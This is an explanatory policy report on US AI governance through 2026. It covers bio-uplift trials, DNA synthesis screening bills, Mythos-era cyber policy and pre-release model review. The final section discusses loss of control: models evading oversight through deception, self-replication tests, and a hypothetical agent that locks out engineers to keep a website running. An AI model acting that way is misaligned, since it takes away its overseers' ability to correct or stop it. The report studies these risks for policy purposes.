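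The trial had too few successes to rule out a moderate effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The range around that estimate was 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with AI hindering novices slightly or helping them a lot.

Sceptics can reasonably argue from these studies that written tests exaggerate the danger. In their view, much of the dangerous information is already public, and most would-be attackers are held back by a lack of hands-on skill, which a chatbot cannot easily supply. Companies that warn about the danger, they might add, may be advertising how clever their models are.

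The best reply is that the laboratory trial tested models that are now well over a year old, and AI has improved quickly since. Its failure to find an effect in mid-2025 is weak evidence about late 2026. The participants were also complete novices. Someone with a biology degree but no experience with viruses might get more out of the same advice, and there are many more such people than expert virologists. Even a small increase in the chance of success matters a great deal if a success could kill millions of people.

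The evidence so far still favours the sceptics, but their case applies mostly to restrictions on AI models. DNA screening would be worth having even if chatbots gave attackers no help, because it also works against those who never use AI.

### The companies' safeguards

AI companies took precautions before the evidence was settled. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, including filters that block answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic said it had not established that the model needed these protections, but could no longer rule it out. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent in July, treating it as highly capable in biology without definite proof that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

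In 2026 some companies turned to safeguards involving biological design tools and DNA suppliers. Google DeepMind developed a way to watermark AI-generated proteins without impairing their function, according to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. The watermark could let a supplier recognise that a sequence came from a particular AI tool. The method is only a proof of concept, and it would not help with tools whose developers decline to use it.

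No federal rule requires any of these safeguards, and they do little about open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, which users can run without filters.

### Why did support last, and did it produce binding rules?

Biosecurity remained a priority after the change of government partly because each party had its own reasons to care about it. Biden's officials took up nucleic acid synthesis screening because of concerns about AI, while Trump's interest grew out of COVID-19, gain-of-function research and distrust of Chinese laboratories. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, credits a "rare convergence" of bipartisan security concerns, industry support and biosecurity incidents.

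Screening also fits well with a policy of AI dominance because it places no requirements on AI developers, which makes it easy for them to support. In June 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for Congress to make screening mandatory. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), leaders of American DNA companies signed too.

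The DNA companies' support is more telling because they would bear the cost. Those that already screen compete against rivals that save money by not screening, and a universal rule would end that disadvantage. The Washington Examiner piece adds a nationalist argument, that Chinese suppliers would have to meet American standards to sell in the United States. Hopkins also sees a risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to benefit itself.

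This support has produced enforceable conditions on federal funding, but no general law. A privately funded laboratory can still buy from a supplier that does not screen, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to start screening. A future president could revise or drop the policy, as Trump did with Biden's.

Congress has considered several ways to close the gap. An early proposal, the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, would have set mandatory standards, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Five Republicans and five Democrats in Congress also wrote to the White House asking for mandatory screening. The *Executive Order 14292 Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would give Trump's May 2025 order the force of law. That would protect the order from a later president but would not by itself set rules for private buyers.

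The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) goes much further. Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it in January. It would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for every company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesizers to people in the United States, regardless of who funds the buyer. The department would audit suppliers, red-team them at random intervals, and run or designate a system to detect when a customer splits an order among several suppliers. Courts could fine a company up to $750,000 and an individual up to $500,000.

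The bill would also limit the burden on researchers by exempting clearly harmless sequences from customer checks and allowing faster reviews for universities with good records. According to Senator Cotton's office, three large suppliers have endorsed it: Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks.

NTI wants Congress to merge the Senate bill with a bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the next Congress. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless they become law first.

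## How has policy on AI-enabled cyberattacks changed?

Until April 2026, both administrations mostly responded to AI-enabled cyberattacks with guidance, research and voluntary cooperation. Then Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. By mid-July, the government had told civilian agencies to fix their most dangerous flaws within three days and opened a clearinghouse for flaws found with AI. The private companies that run most of the country's infrastructure still do not have to take part.

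### Attack, defence and malfunction

Federal policy often mixes three different matters:

- AI used to attack. A criminal gang uses a model to find a way into a water company's network.
- AI used to defend. The water company uses the same model to find the hole first and close it.
- AI failing inside critical infrastructure. The water company lets an AI system control its chlorine, and the system misreads a sensor and overdoses the supply. No attacker is involved.

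A policy that helps with one of these problems can be useless or harmful for another. Keeping a powerful model off the market slows the gang, but may also keep the model from the water company. Testing the chlorine system carefully doesn't keep the gang out.

### Biden's guidance, board and contest

In his 2023 executive order, Biden told the agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector to assess how AI could make that sector more vulnerable to attacks and failures. They finished their first assessments by January 2024. The Treasury published guidance for banks that March, based on 42 interviews. It found that large banks were building their own AI defences while small ones lacked the data and staff to do so.

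The Department of Homeland Security followed in April with guidelines for infrastructure owners. It sorted the risks into attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how people design or install AI. The guidelines were voluntary. Biden had told officials to work towards making parts of them compulsory, but no part became compulsory before he left office.

The department also set up an AI Safety and Security Board of 22 people, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Satya Nadella and Sundar Pichai. In November 2024 the board published a framework on what cloud companies, AI developers and infrastructure owners should each be responsible for. The board was less than a year old when the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees on Trump's first day back in office. Because the dismissals covered every committee, the board's end is weak evidence of his view of AI.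 The same dismissals halted an investigation into Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies, which was probably a greater loss to cyber defence.

Biden's most successful cyber measure was arguably the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest launched in August 2023 by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Teams built systems to find and fix software flaws without human help. At the final in August 2025, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws. The winners, Team Atlanta, received $4 million, and the finalists agreed to make their systems open source.

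Four days before leaving office, Biden ordered the Energy Department to follow the contest with a pilot test of AI defences for the energy sector. Trump cancelled it in June 2025. He kept narrower tasks, such as making data available for research on cyber defence and getting agencies to track flaws in AI software.

### The plans before Mythos

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a new centre through which infrastructure companies could share information about AI-related threats. Homeland Security would lead it, with help from CAISI and the national cyber director. The plan also briefly addressed malfunction, calling for AI in safety-critical uses to be able to detect changes in its own performance.

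The administration's national cyber strategy followed in March 2026. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, the plan and the strategy treat AI as a security capability, an economic asset and an infrastructure issue. Neither put a duty on AI developers. The Treasury had meanwhile announced six resources on using AI securely in finance (Mcarthur, 2026, *US Announces Cybersecurity, AI Risk Management Initiative*).

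### What could Mythos do?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem.

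An attacker who finds a flaw still needs an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, had turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

Outside tests pointed the same way as the numbers from the company, which had an interest in promoting its product. The model solved 73% of UK AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also tested it on "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack on a company network that it later used for Kimi K3. An early version of the model finished 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. UK AISI found that a later version finished 6, and also completed 3 of 10 attempts at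 a second network that no model had beaten.

Sceptics rightly pointed out that the simulated networks were undefended, as they were for Kimi K3, and that the Firefox test used flaws Mozilla had already patched. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and judged Mythos a major advance in building exploits. Most of those benchmarks measure building exploits, so they are weaker evidence about finding new flaws.

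Anthropic gave the model to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. It offered up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start before other developers caught up. The head start was fairly short. By July, Kimi K3, which anyone would soon be able to download, had also completed "The Last Ones", though only once.

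### How officials reacted

Anthropic said in April that it had been discussing the offensive and defensive abilities of its Mythos model with American officials, whom it did not name. By June, the model had become a "major driver of government discussions", according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had added to the concern.

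The Treasury does not normally lead on software security, but Secretary Scott Bessent came to play an important role. In *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, Mueller (2026) reported that warnings about the systems that move money between banks helped set off his concern about AI. Banks feared an outage that would make it hard to send payments. For a finance minister, this danger is much more concrete than an AI system escaping human control, which probably helps explain the speed of what followed.

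Officials' language also changed. When the clearinghouse opened in July, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke of a "wartime footing", according to the White House (2026). The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* quotes a senior official who told reporters that AI had made it possible to find flaws "at a scale that we have not seen before".

The White House's 2025 Action Plan had already warned of AI-enabled cyberattacks before Mythos and made recommendations. Policy has since become more urgent, with the June 2026 order setting deadlines of 30 and 60 days.

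The government also tried to restrict the technology. In June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, a version with more safeguards that the company had just released widely. Anthropic shut both models down for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency was among the users affected. The department let about 100 organisations back in on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. Some of the government's own cyber defenders had been without the models for about two weeks.

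### What did the June order deliver?

Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. Section 2 covers defence, and Section 3 covers voluntary review of models before release. The table compares Section 2's main tasks with what followed.

| Task in section 2 | Lead | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue binding directives to protect civilian federal systems | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | 2 July | Directive on faster patching, 10 June |
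| Help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools | CISA | 2 July | CISA was planning wider access to AI tools in June, after heavy staff cuts |
| Form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | Treasury | 2 July | Announced 14 July |
| Prioritise the defence of military and national security systems | Pentagon and the Committee on National Security Systems | 2 July | The order set no public test of success |
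| Check whether existing grants could fund AI tools for finding flaws | White House budget office | 2 July | The order did not require the office to publish its answer |
| Expand cyber hiring through the US Tech Force | Office of Personnel Management | 1 August | The programme had taken on 10 people when Trump signed |

CISA's directive is the clearest success. Earlier directives usually gave agencies about two weeks to fix the worst flaws, and the new one cut the shortest deadline to three days, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive Improving How Federal Agencies Prioritize the Reduction*. Agencies must fix a flaw fastest when attackers are already using it, when the affected machine faces the internet, when an attack is easy to automate, and when an attack would do serious damage. They can fix less dangerous flaws later. CISA (2026) said one reason for the shorter deadlines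 was that AI may reduce the time between a patch's release and the first attack.

The directive binds only civilian federal agencies, though it affects some companies indirectly. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, required its suppliers to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026.

The help for hospitals, banks and utilities depends much more on money and staff, and Trump provided no new funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that it was unclear how agencies would pay for the tools or the clearinghouse, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for 2027. IANS's *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026) called the work a test of CISA's capacity after it lost expertise.

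Section 2 does not address AI malfunctioning inside infrastructure. A utility could get help scanning its software for flaws, but Trump did not ask anyone to check whether the utility's AI systems were safe to rely on.

### Gold Eagle

The administration named the clearinghouse Gold Eagle and opened it 12 days late, based on the date in K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). Suppose three banks scan the same free software library with AI and all find the same flaw. Without coordination, the library's volunteer maintainer gets three reports, perhaps among dozens of mistaken ones. Gold Eagle is supposed to merge the duplicates, confirm that the flaw is real, decide how urgent it is, and get the patch to everyone who uses the library.

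Reports arrive through VINCE, an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon University. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, says Gold Eagle does not replace VINCE's ordinary process for reporting flaws.

Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that security experts were mostly doubtful about the clearinghouse. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of Corridor, argued that the private sector was already doing the job and that the government should restaff CISA instead. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security said the Treasury lacked the necessary relationships with researchers and software makers, and that Carnegie Mellon's team had too few analysts. She added that researchers outside the scheme would keep scanning whatever they liked.

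Industry had started several similar projects that year, including one from the Linux Foundation and another from Chainguard. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, still saw an important role for government in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. This seems right, because intelligence agencies, unlike volunteer maintainers, know which industries foreign hackers are targeting.

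Moussouris also worried that a central store of unpatched flaws would be a "juicy target". Bracken (2026) reported in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* that bank regulators had to defend their cyber practices to House members on 1 December after the breach of a Treasury system. Gold Eagle's reports come in through Carnegie Mellon, but the Treasury leads the scheme, so the breach will do little to reassure a company deciding whether to share its secrets.

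Companies also want legal protection when they share such information. A 2015 law provides it, but was due to expire on 30 September 2026. A senior official told reporters in July that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the law was not renewed.

### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

The best evidence that AI could favour defenders comes from Mozilla, which used Mythos to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*. Mozilla concluded that the advantage in security was shifting towards defenders. The argument is that a program contains a limited number of flaws, so a developer with a good enough model can eventually find nearly all of them.

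But a patch protects only the people who install it, and attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could often turn patches into working attacks on machines that had not yet installed them. Anthropic's public models could sometimes do this too, once the company switched off their safeguards. If an attacker needs one day to build an attack from a patch, an agency that patches within three days is exposed for two days, and a hospital that patches once a month could be exposed for four weeks.

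Suppose researchers use AI to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. The maintainers write a fix, but word leaks before they can publish it, and attackers now know roughly where to look. Although AI helped defenders find the flaw first, they still have to release and install the fix before attackers exploit the flaw. Website operators may have to restrict access to their sites until they can install it.

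Mozilla is also an unusually capable defender. Many utilities run old equipment they cannot easily patch, and some software has no maintainer left to write a fix.

In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration for mandatory safety standards, independent testing of models and more use of AI in defence (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Testing might delay the release of a dangerous model, but it would not fix the hospital's computers. The June order offers help with fixing them, but does not require the hospital or its software suppliers to patch faster.

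## Why did the Trump administration adopt pre-release model review in 2026?

Trump agreed to pre-release review because Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed several of his senior officials, and because the largest AI companies were willing to accept a short, voluntary process. He nearly dropped the idea, cancelling the signing of a very similar order on 21 May 2026, a few hours before the ceremony. He signed the final version twelve days later without a ceremony.

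### What Trump's advisers wanted

*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (Axios, 2026) reports that in early May the administration was considering having the Pentagon test the safety of AI models used by federal, state and local governments. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, then suggested something much stricter, a licensing system like the one the Food and Drug Administration uses for medicines. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked Hassett on social media, saying the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

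Raw Story's *West Wing hit by 3-way schism*, relaying Politico, describes three camps:

- David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March but still had his ear, wanted as little regulation as possible.
- Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted "greater barriers" around models like Mythos, for fear that China would get hold of them.
- Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Wiles also wanted little regulation, but they wanted companies to volunteer an early look at their models.

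The order is essentially what Bessent and Wiles wanted.

Agencies also fought over who would do the testing. The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep the lead, while the intelligence agencies wanted to do it themselves. The intelligence agencies' case was reasonable, since CAISI's experts do not necessarily have access to classified information or the security agencies' hacking expertise.

Some of Trump's supporters wanted him to go further. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other allies signed a letter urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. Kahn also cites a Future of Life Institute poll in which 87% of Republican voters wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. The result should be treated with some caution because the institute campaigns for stricter rules. The poll came out the day after Trump cancelled the signing.

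### The cancelled signing

Under the May draft, companies could have given the government access to a model up to 90 days before release. Trump invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch him sign it. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air.

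Sacks had phoned Trump that morning and told him that voluntary review would work as a licensing system in practice, and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. Earlier in the week, however, he had attended briefings on the order and reportedly said he would not oppose it. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk has denied killing the order, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*.

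OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the order, so the industry was not united against it. Trump may also have needed little persuading against it. He told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, and one source told Axios that he "just hates regulation".

### What changed in twelve days?

Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, revived the order, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration that it could not put off an order forever because their models would keep getting more powerful. Sacks joined a White House meeting on 1 June by phone. Trump approved the text that night and signed it the next day.

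The main concession was cutting the 90 days to 30. Companies had asked for 14, according to The Western Journal's *Trump Signs Modified AI Executive Order Behind Closed Doors*.

Accounts differ on whether Sacks won anything else. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) says the cancelled version had stricter requirements, and reports that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, pushed for the clause about mandatory licensing. But Frazier and Rozenshtein quote the same clause from a leaked copy of the May draft, and CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* found the two texts largely similar apart from the number of days. Sacks may have secured the clause earlier in the spring, but his phone call probably changed little except the length of the review.

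### Section 3, step by step

The review process is in section 3 of the order. In the White House text, it works like this:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA lead work on a classified benchmark that measures models' cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is over the threshold.
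4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for its secrets and intellectual property.
5. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to get the model early.

Trump gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set this up. He included no penalty for developers that don't participate and did not say what should happen if a model proves dangerous.

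Under the order, the 30 days of government access end when the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", which may be much earlier than the public release date that many news reports use. If a company plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. If the 30 days ran back from public release, the government would get the model on 2 October, a day after the banks. The difference disappears if a company releases a model to everyone at once.

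Under the last part of section 3, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that the White House posted "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models" on the day Trump signed the order.

### How does it compare with Biden's order?

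| | Biden's 2023 order | Trump's 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training compute above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biology models; very large clusters | A classified level of cyber capability |
| Legal force | Compulsory reports under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
| What the government gets | Training plans, security measures and the results of the company's own tests | The model itself, for up to 30 days |
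| Risks covered | CBRN weapons, cyberattack and evading human control | Cyberattack |
| Agency in charge | Commerce Department | NSA for the threshold; Treasury, Pentagon and Homeland Security for the framework |
| Secrecy | Public thresholds, confidential company reports | Classified benchmark and threshold |

Democratic Senator Mark Warner welcomed Trump's order but told reporters that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". He was only partly right, because Trump did not bring back the duty to report.

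Trump's process is better in two ways. An agency that has the model can look for dangers the company never tested for, whereas Biden's officials could only read the company's results. A capability test also avoids the main objection to compute thresholds, because it would cover a small, efficient model that is very good at hacking. But the test can't be run until the model exists, and a company that doesn't know the threshold can't plan for it.

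The narrower range of risks is a real loss. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside section 3, as would a model likely to evade its developer's control. The most capable models tend to be good at many things, so the NSA's threshold will probably catch most of the models that biosecurity experts worry about. But section 3 does not call for testing those models for biological risks. That testing depends on CAISI's separate agreements with companies.

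### Reviews before the framework existed

The administration began intervening before August. Its export controls took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline on 12 June, and it lifted the controls only after the company had worked with officials on security.

Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model" for releases.

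CAISI tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The company released the model to everyone on 9 July, about two weeks after the request became public. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had received a "green light". A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

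Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Meta was slower to take part. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was still pressing Meta to submit models in late June.

Officials were also taking more control over who else got early access. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen their own partners, but by mid-July the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models, according to two people quoted in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report. The order describes developers and the government choosing partners together.

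### The August framework

The White House said it finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, and on 4 August it went over the text with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. It did not publish it. What the public knows comes mostly from unnamed people who were briefed, above all in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an account of the framework's contents:

- It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
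- It leaves out open models, and says that nothing in it restricts them once developers have released them.
- During the review, models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and employees have limited access.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

Officials asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, rather than early versions.

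"National security risks" is undefined, so it could cover more than the cyber capabilities in the June order, possibly including help with biological weapons. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes the limit on employees' access to mean that a company's own staff could not freely use a model while the government reviewed it. If that reading is right, the limit would be one of the few federal measures to affect how companies use unreleased models internally.

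Leaving out open models is the oddest choice. An American company cannot recall an open-weight model after release, so checking it beforehand is more valuable than checking a closed model. The exclusion makes little difference for Chinese models, since their developers would be unlikely to submit them anyway.

It is unclear how many companies have formally joined. Nolan reports that those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* notes that the White House announced no agreements. The best evidence of participation is still the models that companies handed over in June and July, before the framework was ready.

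By late September the review had started to affect Britain. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted to examine new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK institute tested them. An industry source talking to Axios in May had already asked whether early access for Washington would stop companies from sharing models with allies.

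### Can a company refuse?

A company can legally refuse pre-release review. Section 3 gives the government no power to demand a model, and the September accord with six AI companies is also voluntary.

But the clause about licensing is narrow, stating only that section 3 does not authorise a licensing system. In section 5 Trump preserved "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency", which includes export controls. The Commerce Department used them against Anthropic ten days after he signed. OpenAI was already working with officials by then, but any company asked to delay a release in late June knew what had just happened to Anthropic.

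Campus Technology lists other sources of pressure, including federal contracts, research funding and access to classified work. If agencies came to expect participation from their suppliers, the leading developers would have little commercial choice but to take part. The administration has not publicly confirmed any such condition. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, calls the arrangement "soft compliance" in a Chinese news report, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). She argues that once the White House decides a model is a national security risk, its developer has no room to refuse.

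Ji is probably right about companies at the frontier. Her argument applies less well to a developer whose models have not yet raised concerns. The two clearest examples of pressure also predate the framework, so they are weaker evidence of how reviews have worked since then.

### Too weak or too much?

CSIS thought the order was too limited to change much. Most leading developers already let CAISI test their models, so the order mainly extended an existing practice to more agencies. The delay to GPT-5.6 suggests that CSIS underestimated how hard officials would push, though they requested the delay rather than using section 3.

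According to 高, Anthropic wants much more than the order provides, including compulsory testing, independent evaluation and a government power to block high-risk models. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency in charge, "where it can be seen and questioned". Frazier and Rozenshtein note that companies recently released six models in three months, and doubt that CAISI has the resources to review so many.

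People who think the order already goes too far make two main arguments. The first is that a company that waits for a review releases its model later than a competitor that doesn't. Sacks feared that these delays would help China, and OpenAI added that restricting GPT-5.6 kept it from cyber defenders who needed it. The cut from 90 days to 30 partly addresses these concerns, but a month is still a long time in this industry.

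The other argument is about how much discretion the order gives officials. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order "a step in the right direction", but said that giving the NSA's director so much freedom set a "dangerous precedent". He feared that the government could use that freedom against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy. The evidence supports him on the burden. Biden's reporting requirement involved paperwork but did not delay any releases. Within six weeks of Trump's voluntary order, his officials took two Anthropic models off the market and delayed an OpenAI one.

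Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that officials could abuse the process, but think having no process would be worse. They warned in May that without an order the government would still get access to models through back channels, on terms it made up each time. This is a good argument for having rules, but a much weaker one for rules that only a few companies can read.

### The dispute over secrecy

Critics across the political spectrum want the White House to publish the framework. On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked it to explain how it would classify models, who would decide, and how a developer could appeal. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September more than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. The White House had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of its briefings.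 These companies worry that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models, and they cannot find out what approval involves.

It is reasonable to keep the benchmark secret, because detailed tests of hacking ability could help hackers improve their own systems. There is less reason to withhold the framework, because an attacker would learn very little from rules about deadlines, appeals and which models count. Trump's order did not classify the framework, but a White House official defended withholding it in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), saying that just because things are unclassified does not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The White House had still not released the rules on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

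## How have US government documents treated loss of control?

Between 2023 and June 2026, both administrations mentioned loss of control in official documents, usually briefly. They called for research on it and, for a while, for voluntary tests of something close to it. Neither required officials to stop or delay a private company's model that did badly in testing.

### The clause in the 2023 order

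The definition of a dual-use foundation model that Biden signed, as published in the Federal Register, includes models that could pose a serious risk by "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". This clause is fairly narrow. It covers a model that hides its plans from its operators, but arguably not one that openly ignores a shutdown command or acts too fast for anyone to check.

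The clause had little effect on the rest of the order. When Biden told NIST to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, his examples were cybersecurity and biosecurity, not evading control. Evading control was also missing from the minimum list of hazards he gave the Energy Department to test for, which covered nuclear, biological and chemical threats, critical infrastructure and energy security.

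An interim rule required companies to report any tests they had run for self-replication, which was the closest the government came to measuring loss of control. Self-replication is one way for a model to escape control, but a model can also deceive its operators without copying itself.

### Autonomy in the 2024 memorandum

In *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2024) went further by acknowledging that harm could occur "even without malicious intent" and including "system autonomy" among the risks that the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) would assess, alongside cyber, biological and chemical risks. No president came closer in this period to ordering tests of private models for loss of control, though the companies still had to agree to them.

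Biden did not define autonomy, and his more detailed instruction was to test whether models could carry out "malicious" behaviour by themselves. But an AI agent could escape control in a way that is hard to call malicious. For example, a company might tell an agent to keep a website online, and the agent might lock out the engineers trying to take the site down for repairs.

AISI also had to write guidance for developers on at least five topics, including measuring biological, chemical and cyber capabilities and preventing harassment and impersonation. The list did not include keeping control of a model. AISI had to warn developers about models whose capabilities "could be used to harm public safety significantly", which implies a human user.

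### Guidance on misuse

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidance was narrower still. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a second draft released in the last weeks of Biden's term, quotes the order's clause on evading control in a footnote. Another footnote excludes accidental harms to public safety. The draft has long appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse, but none on control.

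In its comments on the first draft, MIRI (2024) had welcomed the guidance on misuse and asked for more on accidents and misalignment. It also noted that these risks overlap, because a criminal who steals a powerful model is unlikely to be very careful about containing it.

NIST's generative AI profile, a voluntary guide from July 2024, lists 12 risks, including invented facts, overreliance on AI and help with CBRN weapons. Loss of control is not on the list. NIST chose to cover risks already supported by evidence and to leave out speculative ones from more advanced future systems. This was a reasonable rule for a guide to products already on sale, but it meant that loss of control would normally be added only after something had gone wrong.

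### The Gladstone report

The government paid for the most alarming document of the period but did not endorse it. In late 2022 the State Department commissioned a study of advanced AI from Gladstone AI, which GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* describes as a four-person firm founded to write such reports and brief officials. The contract was worth $250,000, according to TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024).

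Egan reported for CNN, in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, that Gladstone interviewed more than 200 people, including AI company executives, weapons experts and national security officials. Gladstone concluded that AI could "pose an extinction-level threat to the human species" through weaponization or loss of control. One of its recommendations was that Congress ban training models above a computing power limit set by a new federal agency.

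*Defense in Depth*, a Gladstone AI report (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), states on its cover that its views do not reflect those of the State Department or the government. News reports often called it a government-commissioned warning, which is accurate but makes it sound more official than it was. Biden never proposed the limit on training that the report recommended.

The interviews are good evidence that many well-informed people were worried, but they can't show that those people were right. David Bader, a computer scientist, told TheStreet that the report had "a lot of hype" but "also a lot of real-world threats".

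### Control as a kind of reliability

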